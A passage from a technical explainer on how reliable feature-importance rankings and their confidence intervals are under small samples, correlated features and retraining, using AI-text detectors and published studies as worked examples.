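A developer can avoid this conflict by deploying all 25 models and averaging their scores. SHAP values are linear, so the average of the models' signed SHAP values is exactly the SHAP value of the combined detector, as long as the background sample is the same and the explained output is the score being averaged. For example, averaging $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives $\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$, which uses both features equally. The developer has to average the signed values before taking absolute sizes, because opposite contributions from different models cancel in the combined score. Each query then takes about 25 times as much computation.

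### Reporting groups and ties

An outside analyst usually can't retrain the detector, but can still report correlated features as a group. For each case, the analyst adds the group's signed SHAP values, then averages the absolute value of that sum over many cases. For example, if two measures of vocabulary contribute +0.20 and −0.15 to an essay's score, the group contributes +0.05. Adding the absolute values instead would give 0.35 and exaggerate the group's effect.

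On artificial data correlated at 0.9, features in the same group changed order in the ranking in 48% of comparisons between models, while features in different groups did so in under 2%. This suggests that a ranking of groups can be stable even when the order within them is not. But correlation alone is a poor reason to combine features, because grouping age and credit history in the Lending Club data would have hidden a large and stable difference between them.

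Ties also discard information. An analyst can keep more of it by stating, for instance, that word variety ranked above entropy in 14 of 25 runs. Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting the range of each feature's SHAP values and ranks, and how often it reached the top three. These summaries don't conflict with the impossibility theorem, since they don't present one order as correct for every model.

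The report should also specify what changed between runs. If the 25 runs used one detector with different background samples, disagreement between them reflects measurement error. If they used 25 retrained detectors, it also reflects differences in what those detectors learned. Neither captures the variation from collecting a new dataset.

### Disagreement between explanation methods

Different explanation methods can also disagree about the same prediction by the same model. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreement. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and several based on gradients. On a news-topic classifier, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

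More sampling would not have reduced the disagreement much, because Krishna and colleagues had already used either enough samples for the explanations to stabilize or far more than earlier work recommended. Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. In a linear detector, for example, the gradient for word variety always equals its weight, while the SHAP value is zero for an essay with average word variety. Both numbers are correct, but their average would have no clear meaning.

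In a further study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more. This could make explanations less confusing, but it changes the model being explained, and two methods that agree can still both mislead readers about whether a feature is related to the label.

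## Importance rankings on small samples

Importance rankings from two small samples can differ for two reasons. The analyst may have explained too few cases, which makes the average SHAP values of a fixed detector imprecise. Or the developer may have trained the detector on too few cases, so that another training set could have produced a detector that relies on other features. Explaining more cases solves only the first problem. Averaging importance over 25 retrained models does not help much if all 25 were trained on the same unrepresentative texts.

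### Too few explained cases

Suppose that feature A has a higher mean absolute SHAP value than feature B over all the texts that a fixed detector might receive. For each text, the analyst subtracts the size of B's SHAP value from the size of A's. Let $d$ be the true average of this difference and $s$ its standard deviation. In a random sample of $m$ independent texts, the average difference has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{m}$ and roughly follows a normal distribution around $d$. The sample puts B above A when this average falls below zero, so

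$$P(\text{wrong order}) \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{d\sqrt{m}}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

With a gap of $d = 0.01$ and a spread of $s = 0.08$, the chance of ranking two features in the wrong order is about 19% with 50 texts, 4% with 200 and 0.02% with 800. Keeping that chance at 5% requires $2.71\,s^2/d^2$ texts, which is 173 here, and a gap half as large would require four times as many. A ranking of 14 features has 13 pairs of neighbours. If every pair had this gap and spread, a ranking from 200 texts would have 0.5 pairs in the wrong order on average.

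The same formula applies to single retrained models, with $m = 1$ and with $d$ and $s$ measured across models. Caraker and colleagues compared it with the observed flip rates of 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets. For gaps between 0.5 and 1 standard deviations, the formula predicted a flip rate of 22.7%, and the observed rate was 22.9%. It was also close for larger gaps. For smaller gaps, it predicted 40%, but the observed rate was 18%. One possible reason is that many of these pairs were features the models hardly used, whose importances can tie at zero.

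The calculation assumes exact SHAP values. If the analyst uses the same 100 background texts for every explanation, an unrepresentative background shifts all the values together, and explaining more texts won't remove that error.

The normal approximation also works badly for features that matter only in rare cases. For example, a detector might add a fixed amount to the score when a text contains a phrase found in 2% of texts. Half of the phrase's mean absolute SHAP value comes from that 2%. A sample of 50 texts has a 36% chance of not containing the phrase at all, and the estimated importance is then about half the true value. If three of the 50 texts contain it, the estimate is about double the true value.

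### Stable rankings from 50 cases

Fifty cases can be enough to rank features by importance. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained random forests on seven regression datasets, on subjects such as house prices and air quality. They ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value over 50, 100 or 300 cases and compared each ranking with a reference ranking based on up to 600. Averaged over 20 random splits of the data, the correlation between the 50-case rankings and the reference was 0.96 to 1.00, depending on the dataset. Their top five features overlapped with the reference's by 92% to 100%.

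These results are consistent with the formula. Both rankings in each split came from the same fitted forest, so the test varied only the number of explained cases. Many of the gaps were also large. In Kim and colleagues' example for California house prices, median income has an importance of 0.534 and the next feature 0.194. With that gap of 0.34, a sample of 50 cases gives the right order at least 99% of the time if $s$ is below about 1.0, which is nearly twice the importance of median income.

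Some of the agreement was also automatic, because two of the datasets have only four or five usable features, so any two top-five lists must contain the same features. The samples came from the same pool as the reference and may have shared cases with it.

A high correlation can also hide changes in the order of features with similar importances. In a dataset on the energy efficiency of buildings, the top three importances are 0.266, 0.255 and 0.253. Rankings from 50 cases had an average correlation of 0.992 with the reference ranking. Because the dataset has only eight features, swapping one pair of neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.976. One such swap in about a third of the splits, with no changes in the rest, would therefore give an average of 0.992.

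*Explainability by Design* (2026) reports somewhat lower agreement for a network that identifies which system generated a fake voice. Importance calculated in batches of 8 to 256 recordings and then aggregated had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.92 with importance calculated on all the recordings at once. The correlation was much lower for batches of one recording. Because the study aggregated the batches, the result doesn't show how closely importance calculated on a single sample of eight recordings would match importance calculated on all of them.

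### Too few training cases

A linear model shows why explaining more cases cannot make up for a small training set. Suppose that a model predicts a number by adding up weighted features. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1, and so does the part of the number that no feature can predict. A's true weight is 0.30 and B's is 0.20. If A and B have a correlation of $r$ and are unrelated to the other features, the difference between their fitted weights after training on $n$ cases has a standard error of about

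$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(1-r)}}$$

If the two features have distributions of the same shape, their mean absolute SHAP values are proportional to the sizes of their weights. The ranking is therefore wrong whenever the fitted weights are in the wrong order.

| Training cases | Chance of the wrong order, $r = 0$ | Chance of the wrong order, $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 41% |
| 400 | 8% | 33% |
| 1,600 | 0.2% | 19% |

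At a correlation of 0.9, the same reliability takes ten times as many training cases. The formula doesn't include the number of explained cases. Explaining more cases would measure the model's weights more precisely, but it wouldn't correct errors in those weights.

When both numbers are limited, the two sources of error add up. If the true gap between A and B varies between training sets with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the chance of the wrong order becomes

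$$\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + s^2/m}}\right)$$

With $\tau = 0.01$ and the earlier values of $d$ and $s$, the chance falls from 25% with 50 explained texts to 17% with 800, and explaining more texts cannot bring it below 16%. This limit applies to claims about AI-text detectors in general, not to an audit of one deployed detector.

Small training sets also make irrelevant features look important. In the linear example, an irrelevant feature's fitted weight averages zero over many training sets but is almost never exactly zero in any one of them. Its average absolute value is 0.08 with 100 training cases and 0.008 with 10,000. Because mean absolute SHAP discards the sign, averaging it over many small training sets does not cancel this error.

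### Studies that resample the training data

Analysts rarely have a second training set, but they can imitate one with a bootstrap sample of the original data and train a new model on it.

In *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) compared the importance of predictors across bootstrap models, using neural networks that predict coronary heart disease. Their data came from 4,434 people in the Framingham Heart Study, with six predictors: sex, age, cholesterol, body mass index, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure. The two blood pressure readings were the most important predictors in one bootstrap model but ranked at the bottom in some others.

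The ranking changed even with more than 700 people per predictor, so a large dataset doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. The two pressures tend to rise and fall together, which makes their separate weights hard to estimate. Neural networks also vary with their random starting weights, so resampling may not explain all of the change.

Matijevic and Yau propose adding a penalty during training that keeps a network's predictions close to those of the bootstrap models. On the Framingham data, this reduced the average distance to the median bootstrap prediction from 0.088 to 0.057. They argue that the method also preserves interpretability because it produces a single model instead of an ensemble whose members use the predictors differently. But a single model always has a single ranking, whether or not that ranking would recur in another sample. Testing whether it recurs would require applying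 the method to several samples and comparing the rankings.

*Anthropometrics, physical fitness, and sport-specific performance of young German canoe sprint athletes* reports feature ranks from an XGBoost model refitted on each of 200 bootstrap samples. After each refit, the study ranked 12 features by their SHAP values in 30 validation cases. The table gives six of the features.

| Feature | Median rank | Range of the middle 95% of ranks |
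|---|---|---|
| Time over 2,000 m on the water | 1 | 1–2 |
| Bench press and bench pull | 2 | 1–6 |
| Endurance run | 5 | 2–11 |
| Sitting height | 6 | 2–11 |
| Body height | 6 | 3–12 |
| Body mass | 10 | 5–12 |

In the original analysis, sitting height was among the top three features. The bootstrap gives little support for that, since sitting height's rank could be almost anything from second to eleventh. Only the 2,000 m time has a clearly established rank. The ranges reflect both the small training set and the small number of cases explained (30), so they don't show which of the two the researchers should increase.

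A very similar procedure can give much more reassuring results. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* drew 100 bootstrap samples from 165 patients and found the same five features at the top in 98 to 100 of them. The study concludes that the rankings are not artefacts of particular data splits. However, its listed steps are drawing a sample, computing SHAP values for the best model and ranking the features, with no mention of refitting the model. If the researchers kept the model fixed, they tested only whether the rankings depend on which patients are explained, and a model trained on 165 other children might still rank the features differently.

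Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, examined a broader range of models and importance measures. They divided each dataset into training and test cases at random 100 times, retrained the models and compared the top of the rankings. One of their measures is the average overlap,

$$\text{AO}@k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{|A_j \cap B_j|}{j}$$

where $A_j$ and $B_j$ are the sets of the top $j$ features in the two rankings. For the rankings A, B, C and B, A, C, the overlaps at the three depths are 0, 1 and 1, so the average overlap is 0.67. A measure that ignores order within the top three would give 1.

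The rankings were often unstable, and less stable than the predictions. On one DNA dataset, permutation importance with a random forest had an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. No method was the most stable on every dataset. Gan and colleagues also found no general association between a model's accuracy and the stability of its ranking. High accuracy on held-out texts therefore isn't evidence that a detector's top five features would be the same in a new sample.

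In an experiment on simulated data in *RoSHAP* (2026), a single round of SHAP placed only four of the ten informative features in the top 12. It gave zero or nearly zero importance to several of the others, including the one the researchers had made the strongest. Combining the results of repeated bootstrap fits recovered the informative features more consistently.

### Gene lists

Cancer researchers ran into the same problem in the early 2000s, when they began measuring thousands of genes in each tumour and selecting those that best predicted the patient's outcome. Two well-known lists for breast cancer, with 70 and 76 genes, had only three genes in common.

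Stefan Michiels and colleagues (2005), in *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays*, reanalysed the seven largest studies that used gene activity to predict how patients' cancer would progress. From each study, they repeatedly drew random training sets of different sizes and selected the genes most correlated with the outcome. The selected genes depended heavily on which patients were in the training set. In all but one of the studies, larger training sets led to fewer errors on the remaining patients. In five of the seven, the predictions were no better than chance.

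In *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list* (2006), Liat Ein-Dor and colleagues calculated that two independent breast cancer studies would each need several thousand patients for their gene lists to typically overlap by 50%. Most studies at the time had no more than a few hundred.

The number is so large because many genes are about equally good predictors. With 100 patients, a correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so two genes with true correlations of 0.30 and 0.25 are only half a standard error apart. Thousands of other genes are candidates for the same places in the ranking. With 2,500 patients, the standard error is about 0.02.

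The estimate is more relevant to text detectors that use hundreds of features or thousands of separate words. It doesn't carry over directly to a detector with 14 features, which has far fewer candidates to rank and may have larger gaps in importance between them. A classifier built on an unstable gene list can still predict well, since correlated genes can substitute for one another. But it would be a mistake to treat the 70 genes on one list as the ones that matter for the disease.

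### Why the top feature's importance is too high

Even if the top-ranked feature is the most important, its estimated importance is likely to be too high. Picking the highest estimate favours features that are important, but also features whose estimates are too high by chance in this sample.

Suppose that 20 features are equally important and that their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.01. The largest of 20 such errors averages 1.87 standard errors, so the top feature's estimate will be about 0.019 too high. If every feature's true importance is 0.05, the top feature's estimate will be about 0.069, which is 37% too high, and the lowest-ranked feature's will be about 0.031. A reader could easily mistake this gap for a large difference in importance.

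The overstatement grows slowly with the number of features, from an expected 0.025 with 100 features to 0.032 with 1,000. Using four times as many cases halves it, provided that the standard error reflects whichever shortage of data is causing the overstatement.

This bias is small for a feature that is far ahead of the others. With two equally important features and the same standard error, the expected excess is 0.006. If the true importance of one feature is 0.03 higher than the other's, the expected excess falls to 0.0006.

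The simplest remedy is to choose the top feature in one part of the data and measure its importance in another. The new estimate also has error, but that error didn't affect which feature the analyst chose. If the concern is error from the training set, the analyst must also train a new model on the second part, because the old model's errors affect its explanations of any cases, including new ones.

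### Rare classes and missing values

Fraud and phishing datasets can contain many cases but few from the class of interest. If an analyst compares the average of a feature in $n_1$ fraudulent and $n_0$ legitimate payments, the difference has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the feature's standard deviation within each class. With 10 fraudulent payments and 990 legitimate ones, this is $0.32\sigma$, about the same as with 20 of each. The 1,000 payments are therefore worth about 40 in a balanced sample, and adding another million legitimate payments would hardly change that.

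Caraker and colleagues measured the effect of class imbalance on rankings using artificial data with two groups of five correlated features. They trained 30 models at each level of imbalance and counted how many of the 20 pairs of features within the groups had an unstable order. The count was 7 when the classes were equally common, 19 when one class was three times as common as the other, and 20 when it was five times as common. In a related test, deleting 10% of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20.

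In a small study, even moderate imbalance can leave few patients in the smaller outcome group. *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery* covers 88 patients who had surgery for fractures, and the smaller outcome group contained 23 patients for one measure and 31 for another. A risk factor found in 10% of patients would occur in only two or three of the 23. According to the paper, small-sample instability may explain a counterintuitive result for bone density.

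Developers sometimes try to fix class imbalance with SMOTE, which creates artificial cases of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. This gives the classifier more training cases but adds no new information about the rare class. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, tested four kinds of tree-based model on three business datasets and found that SMOTE affected the stability of explanations as well as predictive performance. They measured stability by adding a little noise to the inputs of a trained model and checking how much the SHAP values changed. This test therefore doesn't show directly whether the importance ranking would recur in a new sample.

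Permutation importance can be particularly noisy on small test sets. An accurate classifier makes few errors, and with 100 test cases its error rate can change only in steps of one percentage point. The importance scores of several features may therefore differ by only one or two misclassified cases. In Caraker and colleagues' breast-cancer experiments, 91% of feature pairs were unstable under permutation importance and 41% under TreeSHAP.

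### Many features, chosen on the same data

Every extra feature adds a candidate for the top places and makes the usual correlation between rankings less informative. In a test by Caraker and colleagues on newsgroup messages, with up to 1,000 words as features, the rankings from 50 models had an average correlation of 0.905, yet the most important word was unstable in 60% of the messages.

Analysts often shorten a long list of features before training the final model. If they use the labels to do this and then test stability only on the features that remain, noise can look reliable. Suppose a dataset has 100 cases and 1,000 features, none of them related to the label. The strongest correlation between a feature and the label in the sample will typically be about 0.33 in absolute value. In bootstrap samples drawn from the same 100 cases, that feature's correlation will vary around its original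 value with a standard error of about 0.09, so its sign will be the same in nearly every one.

The bootstrap treats the original sample as if it were the population, so the resamples tend to reproduce a chance association in that sample as if it were real. Repeating the selection step in each resample doesn't completely remove this problem, but it shows how often other noise features would have been selected instead. Only new data can show that the association was a coincidence.

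### Repeating the whole pipeline

A useful way to check stability is to resample the original cases before using the labels for anything. For each resample, the analyst repeats every data-dependent step: filling in missing values, selecting features, tuning the settings, training the model, drawing the background sample and computing the importances. The analyst should explain cases that the resample left out. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original cases on average.

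Texts by the same author, or AI texts generated from the same prompt, are not independent. The analyst should resample whole authors or prompts, because otherwise near-copies end up in both the training cases and the cases being explained.

To check its importance rankings, *Development and internal validation of a post-retrieval machine learning models* refitted a random forest on 1,000 bootstrap samples, but drew them from the test set instead of the training set. The check therefore measures the stability of rankings from models fitted to test data. These rankings may be less stable than those of the model the study proposes, because test sets are usually much smaller than training sets.

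The same study records each feature's average rank, the standard deviation of its rank and how often it reached the top three. It rates a feature's stability as high if the feature reached the top three in at least 80% of the resamples, moderate if it did in at least 60% but less than 80%, and low otherwise. *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission* retrains its model on 100 bootstrap samples and counts how often each feature is in the top ten.

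The percentage of times a feature ranks near the top should be compared with what chance would produce. With 14 features, a feature ranked at random would be in the top three 21% of the time. With the 12 features of the canoe study, it would be in the top ten 83% of the time, enough to pass an 80% cut-off. Reporting the full range of ranks avoids this problem, although turning that range into a valid confidence interval requires further corrections.

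*RoSHAP* suggests that ten bootstrap samples may be enough, since almost every case will appear in at least one of them, and that this takes about 1% of the computation needed for 1,000. But covering all the cases doesn't give a precise estimate of how often a feature ranks in the top three. If the true frequency is 80%, the estimate has a standard error of 13 percentage points with ten resamples, 4 with 100 and 1.3 with 1,000. Ten are enough to reveal a badly unstable ranking but not to distinguish a frequency of 60% from one of 80%.

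Comparing every pair of runs provides less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would. Balfaqih and Arief compared 190 pairs of rankings, but all of them came from 20 runs.

Cross-validation is an alternative that takes less extra work, since many developers already use it to measure accuracy. It divides the data into, say, five parts and trains five models, each on four of the parts. Any two of these models share three-quarters of their training cases, so their rankings should agree more than rankings from separate datasets would. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), a study of models that track students' learning, notes this overlap in its own check and adds that a stable global ranking doesn't show that the explanation for any one student is stable.

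An analyst can compare models that share no training cases by splitting the data into two random halves and running the whole pipeline on each. With 400 texts, this shows how well two rankings agree when each comes from a separate set of 200. Repeating the split many times helps because a single split may show high agreement by chance. The ranking from all 400 texts will usually be somewhat more stable than the rankings from 200.

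Repeating the exercise with quarters of the data gives some idea of whether more texts would help. Suppose two rankings share an average of two of their top five features when each is based on 100 texts, and four when each is based on 200. The top five is becoming more stable as the sample grows, so collecting more texts is probably worthwhile. If the overlap stays at two, the features may be close to interchangeable, and reporting them as a group may be more useful than collecting a few hundred more texts.

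## Confidence intervals for importance values and ranks

A confidence interval for a feature's importance can apply to one fixed detector, the procedure that trained it, or the population of cases. *xplainfi* calls these model, learner and data-generating-process importance. Valid intervals for the three can differ widely. In the A, B, C example where C always equals A, shuffling A raises the detector's squared error by 0.10. If half of all retrained detectors used C in place of A, the average rise across them would be 0.05. The best possible predictor can do equally well without A by using C, so A's population importance is zero. With enough data, the three 95% intervals could be 0.09 to 0.11, 0.04 to 0.06 and −0.01 to 0.01.

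### One fixed detector

An interval for one fixed detector requires only query access and a sample of cases:

1. Collect cases that played no part in training.
2. For each case, calculate the feature's contribution. For mean absolute SHAP, this is the size of the SHAP value. For permutation importance, it is the rise in that case's error, averaged over several shuffles.
3. Average the contributions and go about two standard errors either way.

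If the absolute SHAP values of a feature in 200 texts have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the standard error of the mean is 0.0057 and the 95% confidence interval is 0.089 to 0.111. This assumes that the texts are drawn independently from the population of texts the detector will be used on, and that a few extreme values don't dominate the mean.

If you shuffle a feature ten times on the same cases, the spread of the ten permutation importance values leaves out most of the uncertainty. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) measured how much permutation importance varied as they changed the number of shuffles and the number of cases. More cases reduced the variation, but more shuffles hardly did.

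To compare two features, the analyst should subtract one contribution from the other in each text and calculate an interval for the average difference. If a second feature has an average size of 0.08 and the same standard deviation, its own interval is 0.069 to 0.091, which overlaps the first. But if the two contributions have a correlation of 0.8, so that both tend to be large in the same texts, the standard deviation of the difference is only 0.051. The interval for the difference is then 0.013 to 0.027, and the order is clear. With a correlation of −0.8, the two separate intervals would be the same, but the interval for the difference would be −0.001 to 0.041, and the order would be uncertain.

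Texts that share an author or a source give less information than the same number of independent texts. Suppose the 200 texts come from 20 authors, ten from each, and contributions from the same author have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average is then $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$ times as large as it would be for independent texts, so the 200 texts give about as much information as 54 independent ones. The interval widens from 0.089–0.111 to 0.079–0.121.

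A bootstrap that resamples whole authors accounts for this, but it needs a reasonable number of authors. With five authors, the interval containing the middle 95% of bootstrap averages would be about 63% as wide as it should be, even if the authors' averages were normally distributed.

Using the same background sample for every explanation adds an error that the spread between cases doesn't reflect. Drawing a new background for each case makes these errors independent, so the standard error includes them. But it also makes mean absolute SHAP too high for features with small effects, as explained below.

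### The training procedure

To find out how much retrained detectors rely on a feature, a developer has to retrain the detector. The usual method is to split the data randomly into 80% for training and 20% for testing, train a model, measure the feature's importance on the test data, and repeat this with new splits.

Suppose that 15 refits give an average importance of 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the refits were independent, the standard error would be $0.02/\sqrt{15} = 0.0052$. With only 15 values, a 95% interval extends 2.145 standard errors either way, from 0.009 to 0.031.

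This interval is too narrow because the refits reuse the same texts. Any two training sets share about 80% of their cases, and any two test sets about 20%. If the collection happens to contain unusually long human essays, all 15 results move in the same direction, and their spread doesn't show it. In 2003 Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a larger standard error:

$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}$$

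Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the results and $J$ is the number of refits. In the example, the square root is $\sqrt{1/15 + 0.25} = 0.563$, so the standard error is 0.0113 and the interval is −0.004 to 0.044, which now includes zero.

The second term comes from an assumption about the correlation between refits. If each result has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

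$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)$$

The observed variance $s^2$ is also too small, because its expected value is only $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Dividing the variance of the mean by this value gives $1/J + \rho/(1-\rho)$. Nadeau and Bengio set $\rho$ to the share of cases used for testing, here 0.2, which makes the second term 0.25.

More refits cannot remove that term. With 1,000 refits and no new texts, the naive interval would shrink to 0.019–0.021, while the corrected one would be about 0.000 to 0.040. But the value of $\rho$ is a guess, and it cannot be checked against the 15 results, because a shift common to all of them does not change their spread. If the true correlation were 0.5, the interval should be −0.024 to 0.064.

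According to *xplainfi*, an evaluation by Molnar and colleagues supports using this correction for permutation importance with 10 to 15 refits, though its coverage remains imperfect. *xplainfi* describes the correction as experimental for other importance measures. It also cites Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, who recommend using 25 refits and testing on only 10% of the data. This would change the interval in the example only a little, because the smaller test sets would make each result noisier. If that noise accounts for the whole spread, the interval would be −0.003 to 0.043.

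A corrected interval can exclude zero for a feature that has no effect on the outcome. *xplainfi* illustrates this with artificial data in which the outcome is $2x_1 + x_3$ plus noise, and $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$ but no effect of its own. With XGBoost, the corrected interval for the permutation importance of $x_2$ was 0.0005 to 0.0017, measured as a loss of $R^2$. Models trained this way put a little weight on $x_2$, so the interval may well be right about the training procedure, but it would be wrong to read it as showing that $x_2$ affects the outcome.

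### Refit importance on held-out cases

Refit importance, or LOCO, comes closer to the question of whether a feature adds information about the label. One version needs just two models and a single split:

1. Divide the labelled cases at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, train one model with all the features and another without the feature of interest.
3. For each case in the second half, subtract the full model's error from the smaller model's error.
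4. Average these differences and calculate an interval as for a fixed detector.

Suppose the second half contains 1,000 texts. The smaller model alone misclassifies 40 of them, the full model alone misclassifies 25, and the models are both right or both wrong on the other 935. The average difference is 0.015, its standard error is 0.008, and the interval is −0.001 to 0.031. Pairing helps here too, because the texts on which the models agree cancel out.

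When errors are measured as numbers rather than as right or wrong, the analyst can test the median difference, which a few huge errors cannot distort. The median is useless for the 1,000 texts because 935 of the differences are zero.

This interval applies only to the two models that the analyst trained. In *xplainfi*'s artificial data, one of the four features is noise, unrelated to the outcome and to the other features. A LOCO test with random forests nevertheless gave it an interval of 0.006 to 0.010 and a p-value of about $10^{-33}$. A likely cause is the forest software's default for how many randomly selected features to consider at each split. The default is the square root of the number of features, rounded down, so it is two with all four features but one with three. Removing any feature, even noise, therefore changes how the forest trains.

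Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, give a formula that covers this case. Let $m$ be the best possible prediction, $\hat m$ the full model and $\hat m_{-j}$ the model without feature $j$. If the feature is irrelevant and the error is squared, LOCO on average equals

$$E\big[(m - \hat m_{-j})^2\big] - E\big[(m - \hat m)^2\big]$$

This is zero only if the two models are equally far from the best prediction. Separately trained models rarely are equally far from it. Testing on more cases then narrows the interval around the wrong value.

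The alternative from Reyero Lobo and colleagues keeps one model and replaces the feature's values with new ones that fit the case's other features, as in conditional permutation importance. For an irrelevant feature, the result approaches zero if either the model or the method of drawing new values is accurate, a property they call double robustness. In linear problems, the bias shrinks with the square of the estimation error, while LOCO's shrinks only in proportion to it. This advantage requires the features to have simpler relations to each other than to the label, which may not be true of overlapping measures of vocabulary.

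### The best possible predictor

*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) defines the importance of a feature or group of features as the performance of the best possible predictor that can use all the features, minus that of the best possible predictor that lacks the feature or group. This definition doesn't depend on any trained model. Performance can be accuracy, $R^2$ or the area under the ROC curve, among other measures. Importance can't be negative, because the best predictor can always ignore a feature.

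Nobody has the best possible predictors, so the method approximates them with flexible models and cross-fitting:

1. Divide the cases into, say, five parts.
2. For each part, train a model with the feature and one without it on the other four parts.
3. Measure both models' performance on the part left out.
4. Average the five differences, and use the variation between cases to calculate the standard error.

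Imperfect models do surprisingly little damage. At a maximum, a small change in the predictor has almost no effect on performance, just as a step near the top of a hill barely changes one's height. For $R^2$, the loss from using $f$ instead of the best predictor $f_0$ is exactly

$$\frac{E\big[(f(X)-f_0(X))^2\big]}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

With equal numbers of human and AI texts, the label has a variance of 0.25, so scores that are typically off by 0.10 lower $R^2$ by 0.04, and scores off by 0.05 lower it by 0.01. For this loss to become negligible compared with the standard error as the sample grows, the typical error has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of cases.

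For the same reason, the standard error, unlike Nadeau and Bengio's, has no term for differences between training sets. Omitting this term helps in large samples but is risky in small ones.

Williamson and colleagues tested the intervals on 1,000 artificial datasets at each of several sizes from 100 to 4,000 cases. With two informative features, the coverage of the 95% intervals rose to about 95% as the samples grew, except when random forests or a combination of several models were used without cross-fitting. Cross-fitting matters most for flexible models, which developers usually prefer, because these models fit their own training cases too well. In small samples with many irrelevant features, the intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, but coverage improved with more data.

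The method can also estimate the importance of a group of features, which avoids giving zero importance to each of two duplicated features. Williamson and colleagues analysed 611 HIV viruses with about 800 features to find what makes a virus resistant to an antibody. They tested 13 groups of features. The leading groups were much the same whether they measured accuracy or the area under the ROC curve, but the importance values and p-values depended heavily on the choice of measure.

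### Why intervals fail near zero

If a feature is irrelevant, the best predictors with and without it are the same function. As the sample grows, both fitted models approach that function, so the difference between their errors on each observation shrinks towards zero. The estimated importance and its standard error therefore both shrink towards zero. Their ratio doesn't converge to a normal distribution, and its behaviour depends on which shrinks faster. A test at the 5% level may then give false positives far too often, or almost never, depending on the learning algorithm.

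Williamson and colleagues avoid this by measuring the two performances on different cases. Each measurement has ordinary sampling error, which remains even when the two predictors are the same. With cross-fitting added, the false-positive rate in their simulations stayed at its intended level.

The price is a wider interval. Take the 1,000 texts from the LOCO example and suppose that both models are right about 90% of the time. Measuring each on a separate 500 gives a standard error of

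$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{500} + \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{500}} = 0.019$$

An estimated importance of 0.015 would then have an interval of −0.022 to 0.052, more than twice as wide as the paired interval. An analyst who already knows that a feature matters and wants to estimate how important it is should use the paired version.

In a large enough sample, even a trivial importance becomes statistically significant. Williamson and colleagues therefore provide a test of whether the importance exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose accuracy is 0.92 with the feature on one set of 500 texts and 0.86 without it on another 500. The difference of 0.06 exceeds a threshold of 0.01 by about 2.5 standard errors, so the analyst can conclude that the feature adds more than one percentage point of accuracy.

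### Mean absolute SHAP

Mean absolute SHAP has its own difficulty at zero, because averaging sizes turns noise into importance. Take a useless feature whose true SHAP value is zero in every case, and suppose that the estimates scatter around zero in a normal distribution with standard deviation $t$. Their average size is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; t \approx 0.8t$$

With $t = 0.01$, the feature gets an importance of 0.008. Explaining more cases narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the bias. With 10,000 cases, the ordinary 95% interval is 0.0079 to 0.0081, which excludes the true value of zero. A feature whose true values are all near 0.05 has almost no bias, because the noise rarely changes a value's sign.

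For a fixed detector, the scatter in estimated SHAP values comes from sampling subsets and backgrounds, so more queries per case reduce it. An analyst can also estimate every SHAP value twice, with independent subsets and backgrounds, and multiply the second estimate by the sign of the first. If the estimates are unbiased, these products average zero for a useless feature. For other features, the average slightly understates the importance, because the first estimate occasionally has the wrong sign.

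Whitehouse and colleagues address a harder problem, estimating the mean absolute SHAP value of the best possible predictor. The obvious approach is a plug-in estimate, which uses a trained model in place of the best one and averages the absolute values of its SHAP values. But the model's errors carry over into the SHAP values, and they usually shrink more slowly than the standard error as the sample grows.

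Suppose the bias shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$ and the standard error as $n^{-1/2}$. If the bias equals one standard error with 1,000 cases, it equals two standard errors with 64,000. The coverage of a nominal 95% interval then falls from 83% to 48%, even though the estimate has become more accurate.

The correction is easiest to follow for mean squared SHAP. Suppose the true value for a text is 0.20 and the model gives 0.25. Squaring the estimate gives 0.0625 instead of 0.04. Adding twice the estimate times the error, $2 \times 0.25 \times (0.20 - 0.25) = -0.025$, brings the result to 0.0375. The remaining error of −0.0025 is minus the square of the original error, so small errors almost vanish.

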